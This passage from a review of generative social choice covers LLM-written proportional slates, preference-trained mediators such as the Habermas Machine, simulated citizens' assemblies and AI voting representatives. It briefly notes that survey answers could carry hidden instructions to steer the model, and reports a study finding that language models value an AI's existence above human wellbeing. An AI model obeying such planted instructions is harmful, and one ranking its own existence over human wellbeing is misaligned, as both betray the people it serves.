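The case for using several candidates came from an earlier pilot in November 2023, on how far chatbots should adapt their answers to each user. OpenAI funded the pilot through its Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme. In 50 trials with GPT-4, Fish and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which people the model would write a statement for. Choosing groups of similar people worked best overall, but one of the other three methods produced the winning statement in about two-thirds of the trials. The predictions for this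 experiment cost about $500.

That pilot also ended with a slate of five statements, which called for privacy, user control and truthfulness. In a fresh sample of 100 people, 93 said that one of the statements captured their opinion "mostly" or "perfectly".

### Results on abortion

Three of the five abortion statements were pro-choice and nearly interchangeable. Of the other two, one said abortion should be illegal in most cases, and the other expressed unease about abortion but accepted it after rape or incest, or when the mother's life was in danger. The proportions look about right, since around 60 of the first 100 participants had liked one of the two pro-choice examples best, which entitles them to three of the five statements. About eight had preferred a limit after the first trimester. The slate has no statement for them, but BJR does not require one for so small a group.

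For comparison, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 100 survey responses and asked it for five statements. The second 100 people rated all ten statements without knowing which slate each came from. For each slate, the researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible.

| | Slate from Process 1 | Slate from a simple request |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
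| "Excellently" (5) | 30 people | 28 people |
| Below "well" (3) | 1 person | 3 people |
| Mean rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest dissatisfied coalition | 5 people | 9 people |

The bottom row shows how close each slate came to violating BJR. It gives the size of the largest group that would have had a complaint in favour of a statement from the other slate. A violation requires 20 people. The five people in the first column would have given the top rating to a statement calling for a complete ban on abortion. The nine in the second would have given the top rating to one of the pro-choice statements from Process 1.

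Process 1 did at least as well as a simple request on every measure, but the margins are small. Its slate received one of the top two ratings from 84 people, compared with 78 for the other slate. Fish and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference. Even a significant result would have applied only to these two slates, because each method produced one. Researchers would have to generate many slates with each method to find out whether Process 1 reliably beats a simple request.

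The simple request was also a weak baseline, because it asked for five different beliefs, each with as much appeal as possible, but did not mention proportions. GPT-4o produced a wider range of views, including support for limiting abortion after the first or second trimester, and only two of its five beliefs represented the pro-choice majority. It might have done better if the researchers had told it that they wanted proportional representation.

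### Gaps in the evidence

The pilot tested the predictions on one group of people and the slate on another. GPT-4o predicted how the first group would rate the new statements, but only the second group, for which it made no predictions, saw and rated them. The pilot therefore never compared a predicted rating of a new statement with a real one. It also cannot show that the slate satisfied BJR for the 100 people it was meant to represent. Inviting the first group back to rate the slate would have made both checks possible.

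The second group's results show that the slate suited a similar sample of Americans. But the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, which favors any slate with a good spread of opinions. The average rating across all ten statements was 2.74, but both slates averaged more than 5 after matching. A working system would have to use predictions to match people to statements, and would sometimes get it wrong.

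The check for dissatisfied coalitions is also limited, because BJR covers every statement that anyone could write, and the researchers could test each slate against only the five statements on the other slate. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot settle whether either slate satisfies BJR. Both slates passed it, including the one that GPT-4o wrote without any voting theory.

The accuracy figures also don't show that the theoretical guarantee holds. The theorem by Boehmer and colleagues that allows for errors permits a shortfall in ratings of at least 2β, where β is the largest error in any prediction, but 0.93 is the average error. The average would be the same if 450 of the 500 predictions were off by 0.7 points and the other 50 by 3, and the theorem guarantees nothing with errors of 3 points.

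Even in the best case, where every prediction was off by exactly 0.93 points, the shortfall could be 1.86 points, not counting any errors in the generative query. More testing can find large errors, but it cannot rule out larger ones on statements not yet written. The generative query's errors are even harder to measure, since nobody knows what the best possible statement is. The theorem is useful for designing a process, but it cannot yet be used to certify any real slate.

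### PROSE

PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), the 2025 system by Boehmer and colleagues, also runs on GPT-4o but needs much less information. It can work from a single comment or review per person and a word limit for the slate, whereas the abortion survey took people up to an hour.

With so little text, GPT-4o tended to overrate short, generic statements. PROSE therefore prompts GPT-4o for two scores from 1 to 6, one for how much the person would agree with the statement and one for how many of the person's specific points it includes. It then deducts up to one point from the first score if the second is low.

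Boehmer and colleagues tried PROSE on four datasets. Two each contained 80 online reviews of a birth control pill, and a third contained 80 online reviews of a weight-loss drug. The researchers chose the reviews so that favourable and unfavourable ones were both well represented. The fourth dataset contained comments by 41 people from the Polis conversation in Bowling Green, whom the researchers picked by hand to make sure their suggestions overlapped.

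They compared PROSE with four alternatives:

- GPT-4o writing a proportional slate from the topic alone.
- GPT-4o writing one with everybody's comments in the prompt.
- A clustering method that writes one statement for each group of similar people.
- A version of PROSE that chooses five statements of any length.

The table shows the mean score on a scale from 1 to 6, next to the best of the four alternatives.

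| Dataset | Word limit | PROSE | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, ratings evenly spread | 160 | 3.42 | 3.14 (clustering) |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 160 | 3.87 | 3.28 (clustering) |
| Weight-loss drug | 160 | 3.39 | 3.20 (five statements) |
| Bowling Green | 164 | 3.54 | 3.06 (GPT-4o with comments) |

PROSE scored highest on every dataset, and on three of them its lead over every alternative was statistically significant. On the weight-loss reviews, it was not significantly better than the five-statement version or GPT-4o given only the topic. Oddly, GPT-4o scored higher without the reviews (3.15) than with them (2.75).

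These results partly answer the objection that the opponent in the abortion pilot was weak, since this time GPT-4o was asked for a proportional slate. The matching was also stricter for PROSE, which assigned people to statements using its own predictions, while the slates that GPT-4o wrote on request got the best possible matching after scoring. Boehmer and colleagues calculate that matching PROSE's slates in the same way would typically have raised its average by about 15 per cent.

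However, the scores came from GPT-4o, not from people. Another prompt had the model read each person's text, reason step by step, and judge how well the assigned statement captured it. A score of 3 meant that the statement covered most of the person's opinion but with omissions or contradictions, so the averages are respectable but not high.

Boehmer and colleagues checked this scorer against real votes. For each of 51 Polis users in Bowling Green who had voted often enough on other people's comments, they took five comments the user had supported and five the user had opposed. The scorer gave the supported comments a higher average for 43 of the 51 users. PROSE's own prediction prompt also got 43 right. This is an easy test because the scorer only has to give one set of comments a higher average than the other, while PROSE's lead over the best alternative was only about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

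The researchers also wanted the scorer to be independent of PROSE, so that PROSE would not be used to evaluate its own output. As evidence of independence, they cite a correlation of only 0.13 between how strongly the two prompts separated supported from opposed comments. But each prompt was wrong about eight people, and four of those people were the same. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect only one or two to overlap. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the two prompts share some weaknesses, as we would expect when both use the same model.

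Other evidence also supports caution about automated scoring. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared human and model ratings of summaries of public opinion and found that the correlation never exceeded 0.4. It was about 0.30 to 0.35 for ratings of how well a summary represented a person's opinion.

PROSE's slates did not meet their own fairness condition, cost BJR, either. For each dataset, Boehmer and colleagues sampled 100 of the statements PROSE had generated along the way and counted how many would give a large enough group a legitimate complaint. They found 19 and 14 for the two sets of birth control reviews, 10 for the weight-loss drug and 5 for Bowling Green. The alternatives all did worse, but one such statement is enough to violate cost BJR, so all four slates failed it on the scorer's ratings and PROSE's own matching.

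The slates are also choppy to read. The one for Bowling Green has 19 statements, six of them about traffic, and one of the birth control slates ends with the single word "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues attribute this to the process working down the rating scale. A long statement that suits a large group often just misses the required support at a high level. The process instead selects a short statement aimed at part of the group, which removes some of the long statement's supporters from the pool. At a lower level, the long statement then has too few supporters left, and the process selects another short one.

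### Newer models and practical use

Both systems ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the abortion pilot with a newer one. Newer models write better and can take in far more text, which should help with the generative query. Whether they predict individuals better is less certain. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tested language models as stand-ins for survey respondents and gave each an overall score for how closely it resembled real respondents. The median was 0.64 for the newer generative models and 0.70 for the older entries. The difference could be due to chance, but the scores show no sign of improvement.

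Both teams see obstacles to using these systems for important decisions. Participants' survey answers go into the prompts, so someone could hide instructions to the model in an answer to try to influence the slate. The model may also predict some groups' ratings less accurately or write better statements for some viewpoints than for others. An average error of 0.93 across the whole sample could conceal both kinds of bias. Fish and colleagues want researchers to study and correct such biases before anyone relies on the process for high-stakes decisions. Boehmer and colleagues intend their work "at most" to inform decisions, not to automate them.

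## Training a model to predict what a group would approve

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o without further training and put all the necessary information about a person into the prompt. Another approach is to train a model on many people's ratings so that it can predict new ones, then use the predictions to find new texts or actions that a group would approve of. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this for written statements in 2022, before generative social choice had a name. Others have since proposed doing it for the answers and actions of AI systems.

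### Learning from ratings

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues set out to train a model that could write statements for people who disagree about politics. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in groups of four or five to consider questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. Each person wrote a short opinion. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, drafted statements based on the group's opinions, and everyone rated how much they agreed with each draft and how good it was, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

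The researchers used the ratings to train two models. For the first, they trained Chinchilla further on the drafts that people had rated highly for quality, so that it would write better ones. They ignored agreement at this stage because they wanted drafts that took a variety of positions. The second was a reward model, which takes a question, one person's opinion and a statement, and scores how much that person would agree with the statement. The researchers trained it on pairs of statements that the same person had rated differently, to predict from that person's opinion which one they preferred. The reward model is in effect a trained version of the discriminative query, and it works much like an AI representative of the person whose opinion it is given.

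To produce a statement for a new group, the system writes 16 drafts and predicts how much each member would agree with each one. It then combines the predictions into one score per draft and keeps the draft with the highest score. The combining formula is a social welfare function, which economists use to turn individual wellbeing into a measure for the whole group. Bakker and colleagues used a family of such functions:

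W = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here u is a member's predicted agreement, and α, which is zero or more, controls how much low scores count. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. As α grows, the lowest score counts for more, and in the limit W depends on it alone. This limit is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off person fares. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so W is defined as the geometric mean instead (for three people, the cube root of the product of their scores).

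Suppose three people would rate three drafts as follows.

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Person 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Geometric mean | 3.66 | 4 | 4.48 |

The average selects A, which two people love and the third hates. The minimum selects B, which everyone is lukewarm about, and the geometric mean selects C. All three rules use the same predictions, so even with a perfect reward model, the organiser would still have to decide what is fair.

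Bakker and colleagues found in a separate experiment that the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest rating. A likely reason is that the function only selects from existing drafts. If all 16 are similar compromises, the draft with the highest average rating will often have the highest minimum too.

### How well the trained system did

Groups agreed more with the system's statements than with those of a Chinchilla model that had not been fine-tuned in over 70 per cent of comparisons. Participants also preferred the best of three statements to the best of their fellow members' opinions 65 per cent of the time, although this was an easy comparison to win because nobody had written an opinion as a compromise. On questions that divided a group, about 41 per cent of rounds produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

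Most of the improvement came from better writing. When the researchers showed people a single draft from the trained writer, with no selection by the reward model, agreement was well above that for the untrained model. Selecting the draft with the highest predicted approval raised agreement further, but by less than a third as much on the scale used in their statistical analysis.

The statements reflected the opinions of particular people. The researchers sometimes left a member's opinion out of the prompt without telling anyone. Members whose opinions were left out agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less on the seven-point scale, though they rated its quality about the same.

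Bakker and colleagues also sorted their questions into 110 topics and kept some topics out of the training. On these, the system still outperformed the untrained model, and its best statement beat the best opinion 59.5 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but the new topics weren't very different from the training topics, because Chinchilla had generated all the questions from the same 152 examples, most of which asked whether Britain or its government should adopt some policy.

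### The Habermas Machine

Several of the same researchers went on to build a system that lets people respond to the statements. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works like a mediator who talks to each side in private:

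1. Each member of a group, usually of five, spends five minutes writing an opinion.
2. The system drafts statements and uses a reward model to predict how each member would rank them. It shows the group the drafts that do best in this simulated election, and the members rank those themselves.
3. Each member writes a criticism of the winning statement.
4. The system drafts revised statements in the light of the criticisms, and the members rank these too.
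5. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

A question takes about 15 minutes. The system itself needs only seconds to write a statement.

The simulated election uses rankings instead of the welfare functions that Bakker and colleagues used. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine, argues that welfare functions rest on the questionable assumption that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's. They also reward exaggeration. In the example above, person 3 dislikes A. If she could raise her predicted rating of C from 3 to 7 by writing a more forceful opinion, C's average would rise to 6 and C would replace A as the winner. With rankings, A would still win because the other two people would still put it first.

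However, rankings don't show how strongly she objects. The Habermas Machine can use the Schulze method, which picks the statement that beats every other head-to-head, if there is one, and has a procedure for resolving cycles. It would choose A here, as the average did. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when a language model writes all the candidates.

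Counting votes fairly does little good if the model predicts some people's votes less accurately than others'. Language models may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views, which the essay compares to giving some voters a confusing ballot. The system can partly correct for this by counting several possible rankings for each person, weighted by how likely each one is, so that it doesn't treat an uncertain prediction as a definite vote.

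Tessler and colleagues tested the machine with 5,734 people in the UK. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of about six, picked one member of each at random to mediate, and offered the mediator a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, and people tend to like longer statements, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

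The mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator. It is also unclear whether the machine's statements were fairer. Tessler and colleagues list perceived fairness among its advantages in their summary, but in the detailed results, outside judges found its statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, yet not significantly fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

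Criticism from the members improved the statements. In three further experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. To rule out a simple preference for whatever came last, the researchers had other groups write criticisms and then compare statements that used the criticisms with statements that ignored them. The statements that used them still did better.

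The revisions also gave dissenters' views more weight. The researchers placed each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree" and used these positions to estimate how much weight each side had in the group's statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their weight was 29 per cent in the original statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

Many participants changed their views, though on most questions participants reported no change. Those who changed moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. In one of the three experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. People who only read one another's opinions, with no mediator, did not converge.

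In spring 2023 the researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may well agree on something false.

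The Habermas Machine also provides some evidence that training works better than prompting. Its trained models, based on the 2022 Chinchilla, did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model. Unlike in Bakker and colleagues' findings, the simulated election contributed more to the system's success than any other part.

### From statements to an AI system's conduct

Participants in these experiments ranked the statements themselves, so the predictions only determined which drafts they saw. An AI system that talks to the public has to respond somehow when a user asks for a racist joke or for its view of abortion, and it faces far more of these decisions than the public could vote on. This is the strongest reason for training AI systems on predicted approval.

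Jan Leike (2023), who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued this in *A proposal for importing society's values*, a post on his personal newsletter. He observed that technology companies were mostly settling such questions on their own, and feared that commercial incentives would decide them if nobody set up a better process. The obvious alternative is a mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. But a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. At $200,000 each, a million of them would cost $200 billion.

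Leike therefore proposed to simulate them:

1. Collect questions about values that AI systems face, starting with hard cases for chatbots.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to help them with the facts, and record everything.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a description of that person's background.
4. For a new question, run several copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions into an answer.

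For the third step, he would have each participant write a page or two about their upbringing, politics, moral convictions and formative experiences. He did not think demographic labels would be enough, because people of the same age, sex and class often disagree.

Leike imagined a button next to each ChatGPT answer that would let users object to the answer. Pressing it would start a simulated deliberation on whether the answer was appropriate, and the user could read the whole discussion or join in. If the simulated public disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then into the training data. Leike meant the simulation as a cheap approximation of democratic institutions and did not want it to replace them, so important decisions would still involve real people.

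Developers usually test a model by checking how well it predicts the next word of its training material, but Leike thought this would mostly reward imitating people's phrasing. Participants could also judge how well the model represents them. The best test would be to hold a real mini-public on the same question and see whether it reaches the same decision as the model, but this is also the most expensive test, so developers could use it for only a tiny share of the questions. Leike wanted such checks to continue for as long as the system was in use.

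He acknowledged the drawbacks. Most people would take no part, and few would understand the technology. Models tended to reproduce stereotypes and were bad at simulating how people change their minds. Much would depend on how the system combined the simulated opinions. If a decision went wrong, anyone could read the discussion that led to it, but there would be nobody to blame because no person would have made the decision.

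Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot that consults simulated members of the public before it answers. This is close to Leike's fourth step, with a proof of proportional representation added. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more reserved about AI in deliberation generally. It sees the central problem as the tension between the number of people who take part and the quality of their discussion, and finds that AI promises to ease this tension "with varying degrees of credibility".

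Another way to deal with the number of decisions is to let the public choose general principles. For Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, members of the public proposed principles on Polis and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the results into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model, which shared about half its values with the constitution the company had written itself. Although people actually voted on these principles, a model still has to apply them, because principles such as honesty and respect don't determine what a chatbot should say in every conversation. Leike similarly wrote that a democratic process could produce a constitution but could not judge every training example. Both approaches rely on extrapolation, this one from general principles and the other from people's judgments of particular cases.

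### A simulated citizens' assembly

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the judgments of a simulated public, though without the recorded deliberations that Leike had in mind. They had found that large language models have surprisingly consistent preferences about the state of the world, including some that few people would endorse, such as valuing an AI's existence above human wellbeing. They wanted to replace these preferences with those of a citizens' assembly.

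Their assembly consisted of American citizens simulated by Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta. The researchers gave each citizen an age, occupation, income and other details from US census data, and assigned each one to the Democrats or the Republicans at random. For each of 12,746 questions, six simulated citizens chose between two outcomes. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the split, so that if four of the six preferred the first outcome, the smaller model would choose it with a probability of two-thirds.

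The smaller model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2 per cent of the test questions before the training and 90.6 per cent afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues also report that its political bias visibly decreased, and take this as evidence that the training carried over to other situations.

The experiment shows that a model can learn the preferences of a simulated assembly. Whether real Americans share those preferences is a different matter, because the simulated citizens supplied both the training data and the correct answers for the test. There are reasons for doubt:

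- The citizens voted without any discussion, so the assembly was closer to an opinion poll.
- Random party labels remove the links between party and other characteristics, such as where people live, and leave no room for independents.
- The prompt told simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones, which keeps one party away from its extreme and the other away from the centre.

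Six votes is also a very small sample. If 60 per cent of a large simulated population preferred one outcome, a random panel of six would split evenly 28 per cent of the time and favour the less popular outcome 18 per cent of the time. Some of the majorities in the test must therefore have resulted from who happened to be on the panel.

The test questions were new, but most of the outcomes in them had appeared in training. All the questions used outcomes from a list of 373, so each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The model had to predict how the assembly would compare two outcomes after seeing each of them compared with dozens of others. That is considerably easier than judging an outcome that was not in its training data, which an AI system in everyday use would have to do all the time.

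### How far a sample can reach

In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) asks how many judgments a system would need to answer well on issues the public was never asked about. The framework covers any decision in which a few people represent many, from jury trials to the training of language models.

Each data point records one person's view of one issue. To collect it, someone picks an issue at random, with important issues more likely to come up, then picks a person at random, so nobody has to answer everything. From this sample, the system must choose a policy, which here means an answer to every issue, including those missing from the sample. It chooses from a limited set of policies, which for a language model are the patterns of answers that training could produce.

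On yes-or-no issues, a policy's true score is the probability that a random person agrees with it on a random issue, and its sample score is the share of the recorded judgments that it matches. Qiu's majority rule picks the policy with the highest sample score. This rule can overfit, because if the range of candidate policies is wide enough, some policy will match nearly all the recorded judgments by luck and do badly on other judgments.

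Qiu proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's sample score is within ε of its true score, provided that the number of judgments is at least

(c/ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

The theorem does not specify the constant c, and d is again the VC dimension, which now measures the flexibility of the candidates instead of the complexity of people's opinions. It is the largest number of issues for which the candidates include every possible combination of answers.

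The majority rule therefore comes within 2ε of the best candidate. Suppose ε is 5 percentage points and the best candidate has a true score of 80 per cent. Its sample score is then at least 75 per cent. The winner's sample score is at least as high, so its true score is at least 70 per cent.

With a VC dimension of 1,000, an ε of 5 points and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the formula gives about 5.8 million judgments, multiplied by the unknown constant. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of adjustable parameters, and large language models have billions, so the bound is far too loose for a developer to use in deciding how much data to collect. Real networks often generalise much better than such worst-case results imply. Qiu also argues that tendencies from a model's earlier training limit what later training can produce, which would narrow the range of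 candidates.

The guarantee holds only if new issues come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, meaning that each issue has the same chance of coming up. If a company samples questions that users ask a chatbot and later uses the system to allocate hospital beds, the guarantee does not cover those decisions, however large the sample was. The people must also be a random sample, which paid annotators usually are not.

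Even when the issues come from the same distribution, the bound applies only to the average over all of them. If 1 per cent of the issues are about abortion, a policy could choose the opposite of what everyone wants on every question about abortion and lose only one percentage point. A policy can also score well while giving minorities nothing. If the same 51 per cent of people outnumber the other 49 per cent on every issue, the highest-scoring policy gives the majority what it wants every time, just as the larger camp won every seat on the committee of five.

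With three or more options per issue, a version of Arrow's theorem applies. Qiu asks for three things as the sample grows:

- If everyone prefers x to y, the system should not choose a policy that differs from another candidate only in ranking y above x.
- Its ranking of x and y should depend only on how people rank those two.
- Unless people are evenly divided between x and y, it should settle on one order.

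No system can do all three for every possible population, assuming that every combination of rankings is available as a policy. The proof divides the population into equal blocs, each of which acts like one voter in Arrow's original theorem. Arrow also required that there be no dictator, which is automatic here because the system treats people as interchangeable. More data cannot solve the problem, because if majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, a bigger sample only measures the cycle more accurately.

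Real policies have to be consistent across issues, and Qiu shows that this requirement sometimes provides a way out. Suppose a jury ranks acquittal, community service and prison for each of several defendants. Two of them are burglars, one who stole $5,000 and one who stole $50,000, and the jury considers it unfair to punish the smaller burglary more harshly. Ranking lenient outcomes higher for the $5,000 burglar can never break this rule, but ranking harsh ones higher might. Qiu calls an order "privileged" if switching to it always leaves the policy acceptable. For the $5,000 burglar, the privileged orders all put more lenient outcomes first.

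If the example also includes a defendant in an unrelated fraud case, no rule ties that case to the others. Every order is then privileged, and these orders can run in a circle from acquittal to community service to prison and back to acquittal. Qiu proves that one issue with such a circle is enough to bring back the impossibility. If no issue has one, a satisfactory system exists for at least some sets of policies, but it is not known whether one exists for all of them. A general-purpose AI system deals with so many unrelated issues that it would probably face at least one such circle.

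Qiu leaves two practical questions to future work. One is whether people could gain by misreporting their views, as person 3 could under the average. The other is how much computation it would take to find the best policy.

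## AI representatives that vote for individual people

Leike, like Bakker and colleagues, wanted to use predictions about individuals to find something a whole group would approve of. Other researchers propose giving each citizen or shareholder an AI representative and counting the representatives' votes.

### Virtual democracy

The idea predates ChatGPT. In virtual democracy, as Fish and colleagues describe it, a system automates ethical decisions by learning the preferences of the people with a stake in them, predicting what each would want in the case at hand, and aggregating the predictions. Researchers applied it to autonomous vehicles in 2018, food rescue in 2019 and kidney exchange in 2020. Prediction is useful where voting is impractical, such as when a car is about to crash or each time a shop donates leftover bread to a charity.

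A typical system describes each option by a list of features, such as how near a food bank is, and estimates how much weight each person puts on each feature. According to *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), a common shortcut is to average the weights across all voters and use the averaged model to decide. This can mean that a minority never gets its choice. If 60 of 100 people give nearness a weight of +1 and the other 40 give it −1, the average is +0.2, so the system picks the nearer food bank every time.

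Individual models also need enough data about each person. The Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, has only 13 comparisons per respondent, too few for an accurate personal model. The 2023 paper therefore trained one model per country and had these models vote. That may be sensible, but it no longer represents people whose views are unusual for their country.

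### Separating policies from parties

César Hidalgo proposed a more ambitious version, augmented democracy, in a 2018 talk entitled "A bold idea to replace politicians". Each citizen would train a software agent that could vote on individual policies. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) explain in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* that parties bundle policies together so that voters have fewer options to think about, but voters then have to accept the whole bundle. If software evaluated the options, people could choose policies one by one.

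Bundling issues into one vote can change the result, as Ostrogorski's paradox shows. Suppose five people each vote for the party they agree with on most issues.

| Voter | Tax | Schools | Police | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| 2 | Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| 3 | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| 4 | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| 5 | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |

The Red party wins by three votes to two, although three of the five voters prefer the Blue policy on every single issue.

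Bundles are still useful because policies have to fit together. The Brazilian proposals that Gudiño and colleagues studied include a universal minimum income and an end to income tax for workers earning up to five times the minimum wage. Voters deciding issue by issue could adopt both without considering how to pay for them.

Gudiño and colleagues distinguish augmented democracy, in which each citizen would control their own AI agent, from AI politicians, single systems that are supposed to listen to everyone. One AI politician, an "AI mayor" in the Tokyo suburb of Tama, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. In an augmented democracy, citizens could switch to another supplier if they distrusted the first. This competition reduces the risk of manipulation but does not remove it, since companies and governments still control how the underlying models are made.

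### The Brazilian experiment

During the 2022 presidential election in Brazil, a website called Brazucracia showed volunteers two policy proposals at a time and asked which they preferred. The 67 proposals came mostly from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, on the left, and Jair Bolsonaro, on the right. Gudiño and colleagues used 8,719 choices by 267 people, an average of about 33 each, or 1.5 per cent of the 2,211 possible pairs.

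The researchers fine-tuned six language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama, on the choices of half the participants. Each training example described a person by age group, sex, education, political leaning and place of residence, then gave two proposals and the person's choice. The models then predicted the choices of the other half from similar descriptions. The most accurate, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7 per cent of the time and several others about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

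The researchers also compared each model with a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-leaning people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons across four situations. When left-leaning participants chose between one of Lula's proposals and one that was not his, the rule was right 71 per cent of the time and every model at least 80 per cent. The rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate, and in those cases the models were right 65 to 77 per cent of the time.

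A stronger baseline would ignore the person and always pick the proposal that was more popular in the training half, but Gudiño and colleagues do not report this comparison. Almost anyone would probably choose equal pay for men and women over fertiliser subsidies, for example. When they used the predictions to estimate the whole group's preferences, Gudiño and colleagues found that their choice of which personal details to include made little difference. This suggests that much of the predictions' accuracy came from the proposals' general popularity, though personal details could still have mattered for individuals.

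The descriptions also limit how personal a representative can be. Two young left-wing graduates of the same sex in Rio de Janeiro would get identical representatives. Some representatives would also be unreliable, because all the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals, in some cases more than 30 per cent of the time. All six models were more accurate for left-leaning people than for conservatives or centrists, and for graduates than for non-graduates, even when the researchers balanced the training data.

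In a second experiment, Gudiño and colleagues tested whether predicted votes could make up for a small sample. They calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. They then used the statistic R² to measure how closely the win rates in a sample matched those among all 267 people, with 100 per cent being a perfect match. For a random 5 per cent of participants, the match was about 30 per cent. Adding predicted choices for roughly 50 more people raised it to about 75 per cent. With a sample of 25 per cent, adding predictions raised the match by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

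It makes sense that the gain was so large for the smallest sample. Five per cent is 13 people, who made about 430 choices in total, so each proposal appeared in only about 13 comparisons and its win rate was mostly noise. Even rough predictions help when the data are that noisy. But the population was the 267 volunteers, so the experiment cannot show that 13 people and a language model could represent Brazil.

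### New people and new proposals

A prediction can be new in two ways, because the model may not know the person or may not know the proposal.

| | Proposals that others have judged | Proposals that nobody has judged |
|---|---|---|
| Person's earlier choices available | Filling gaps in a voting record | Voting for a citizen on a new bill |
| Only a description available | The main Brazilian test | Guessing a stranger's view of a new bill |

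In the main Brazilian test, the models predicted new people's choices among 67 proposals after learning from other people's choices among the same 67. An AI representative would usually have to predict a citizen's view of a new bill, though it could have a lot of information about that citizen.

Gudiño and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo some of each person's own choices. The predictions improved the estimate of the group's preferences even more than in the main test, probably because a person's choices are more informative than their age and education. The researchers label part of this test as covering new proposals, but they define those as proposals from outside the 67 and do not explain where they came from. They also report only how well the predictions matched the group, so it is unclear how often a representative would vote correctly on a new bill.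 Broader studies of digital twins can help answer that question.

### From citizens to parties

Gudiño-Rosero, who was lead author on the Brazilian study, has since turned from citizens to political parties, citing concerns about privacy, manipulation and people losing political skills. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) built AI agents for Swiss members of parliament from their votes, speeches and other documents between 2003 and 2023. The data covered 138 politicians in six parties. Each agent stated a position consistent with the politician's real vote, but did not vote itself. A mediating model then combined the positions within each party into a joint statement, which it revised over five rounds of feedback.

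The joint statements were meant to represent a party's internal differences better than its press releases do. To test this, Gudiño-Rosero sorted each party's politicians into factions by voting record and counted how many factions would feel well represented by each text. The test covered 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, though not every party had issued a press release on each. The joint statements clearly beat the press releases on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for the centre-right FDP, but on only 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party and 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party.

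The contest favoured the joint statements, because the agents that graded them had also supplied the feedback for revising them. As a check, Gudiño-Rosero had a model grade the texts using the politicians' speeches on the same proposals. The Social Democrats' result held up, at 7 of 9, while the FDP's fell to 3 of 7. Press releases also serve a different purpose from joint statements, since a party often wants to look united.

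### Standing in for an absent person

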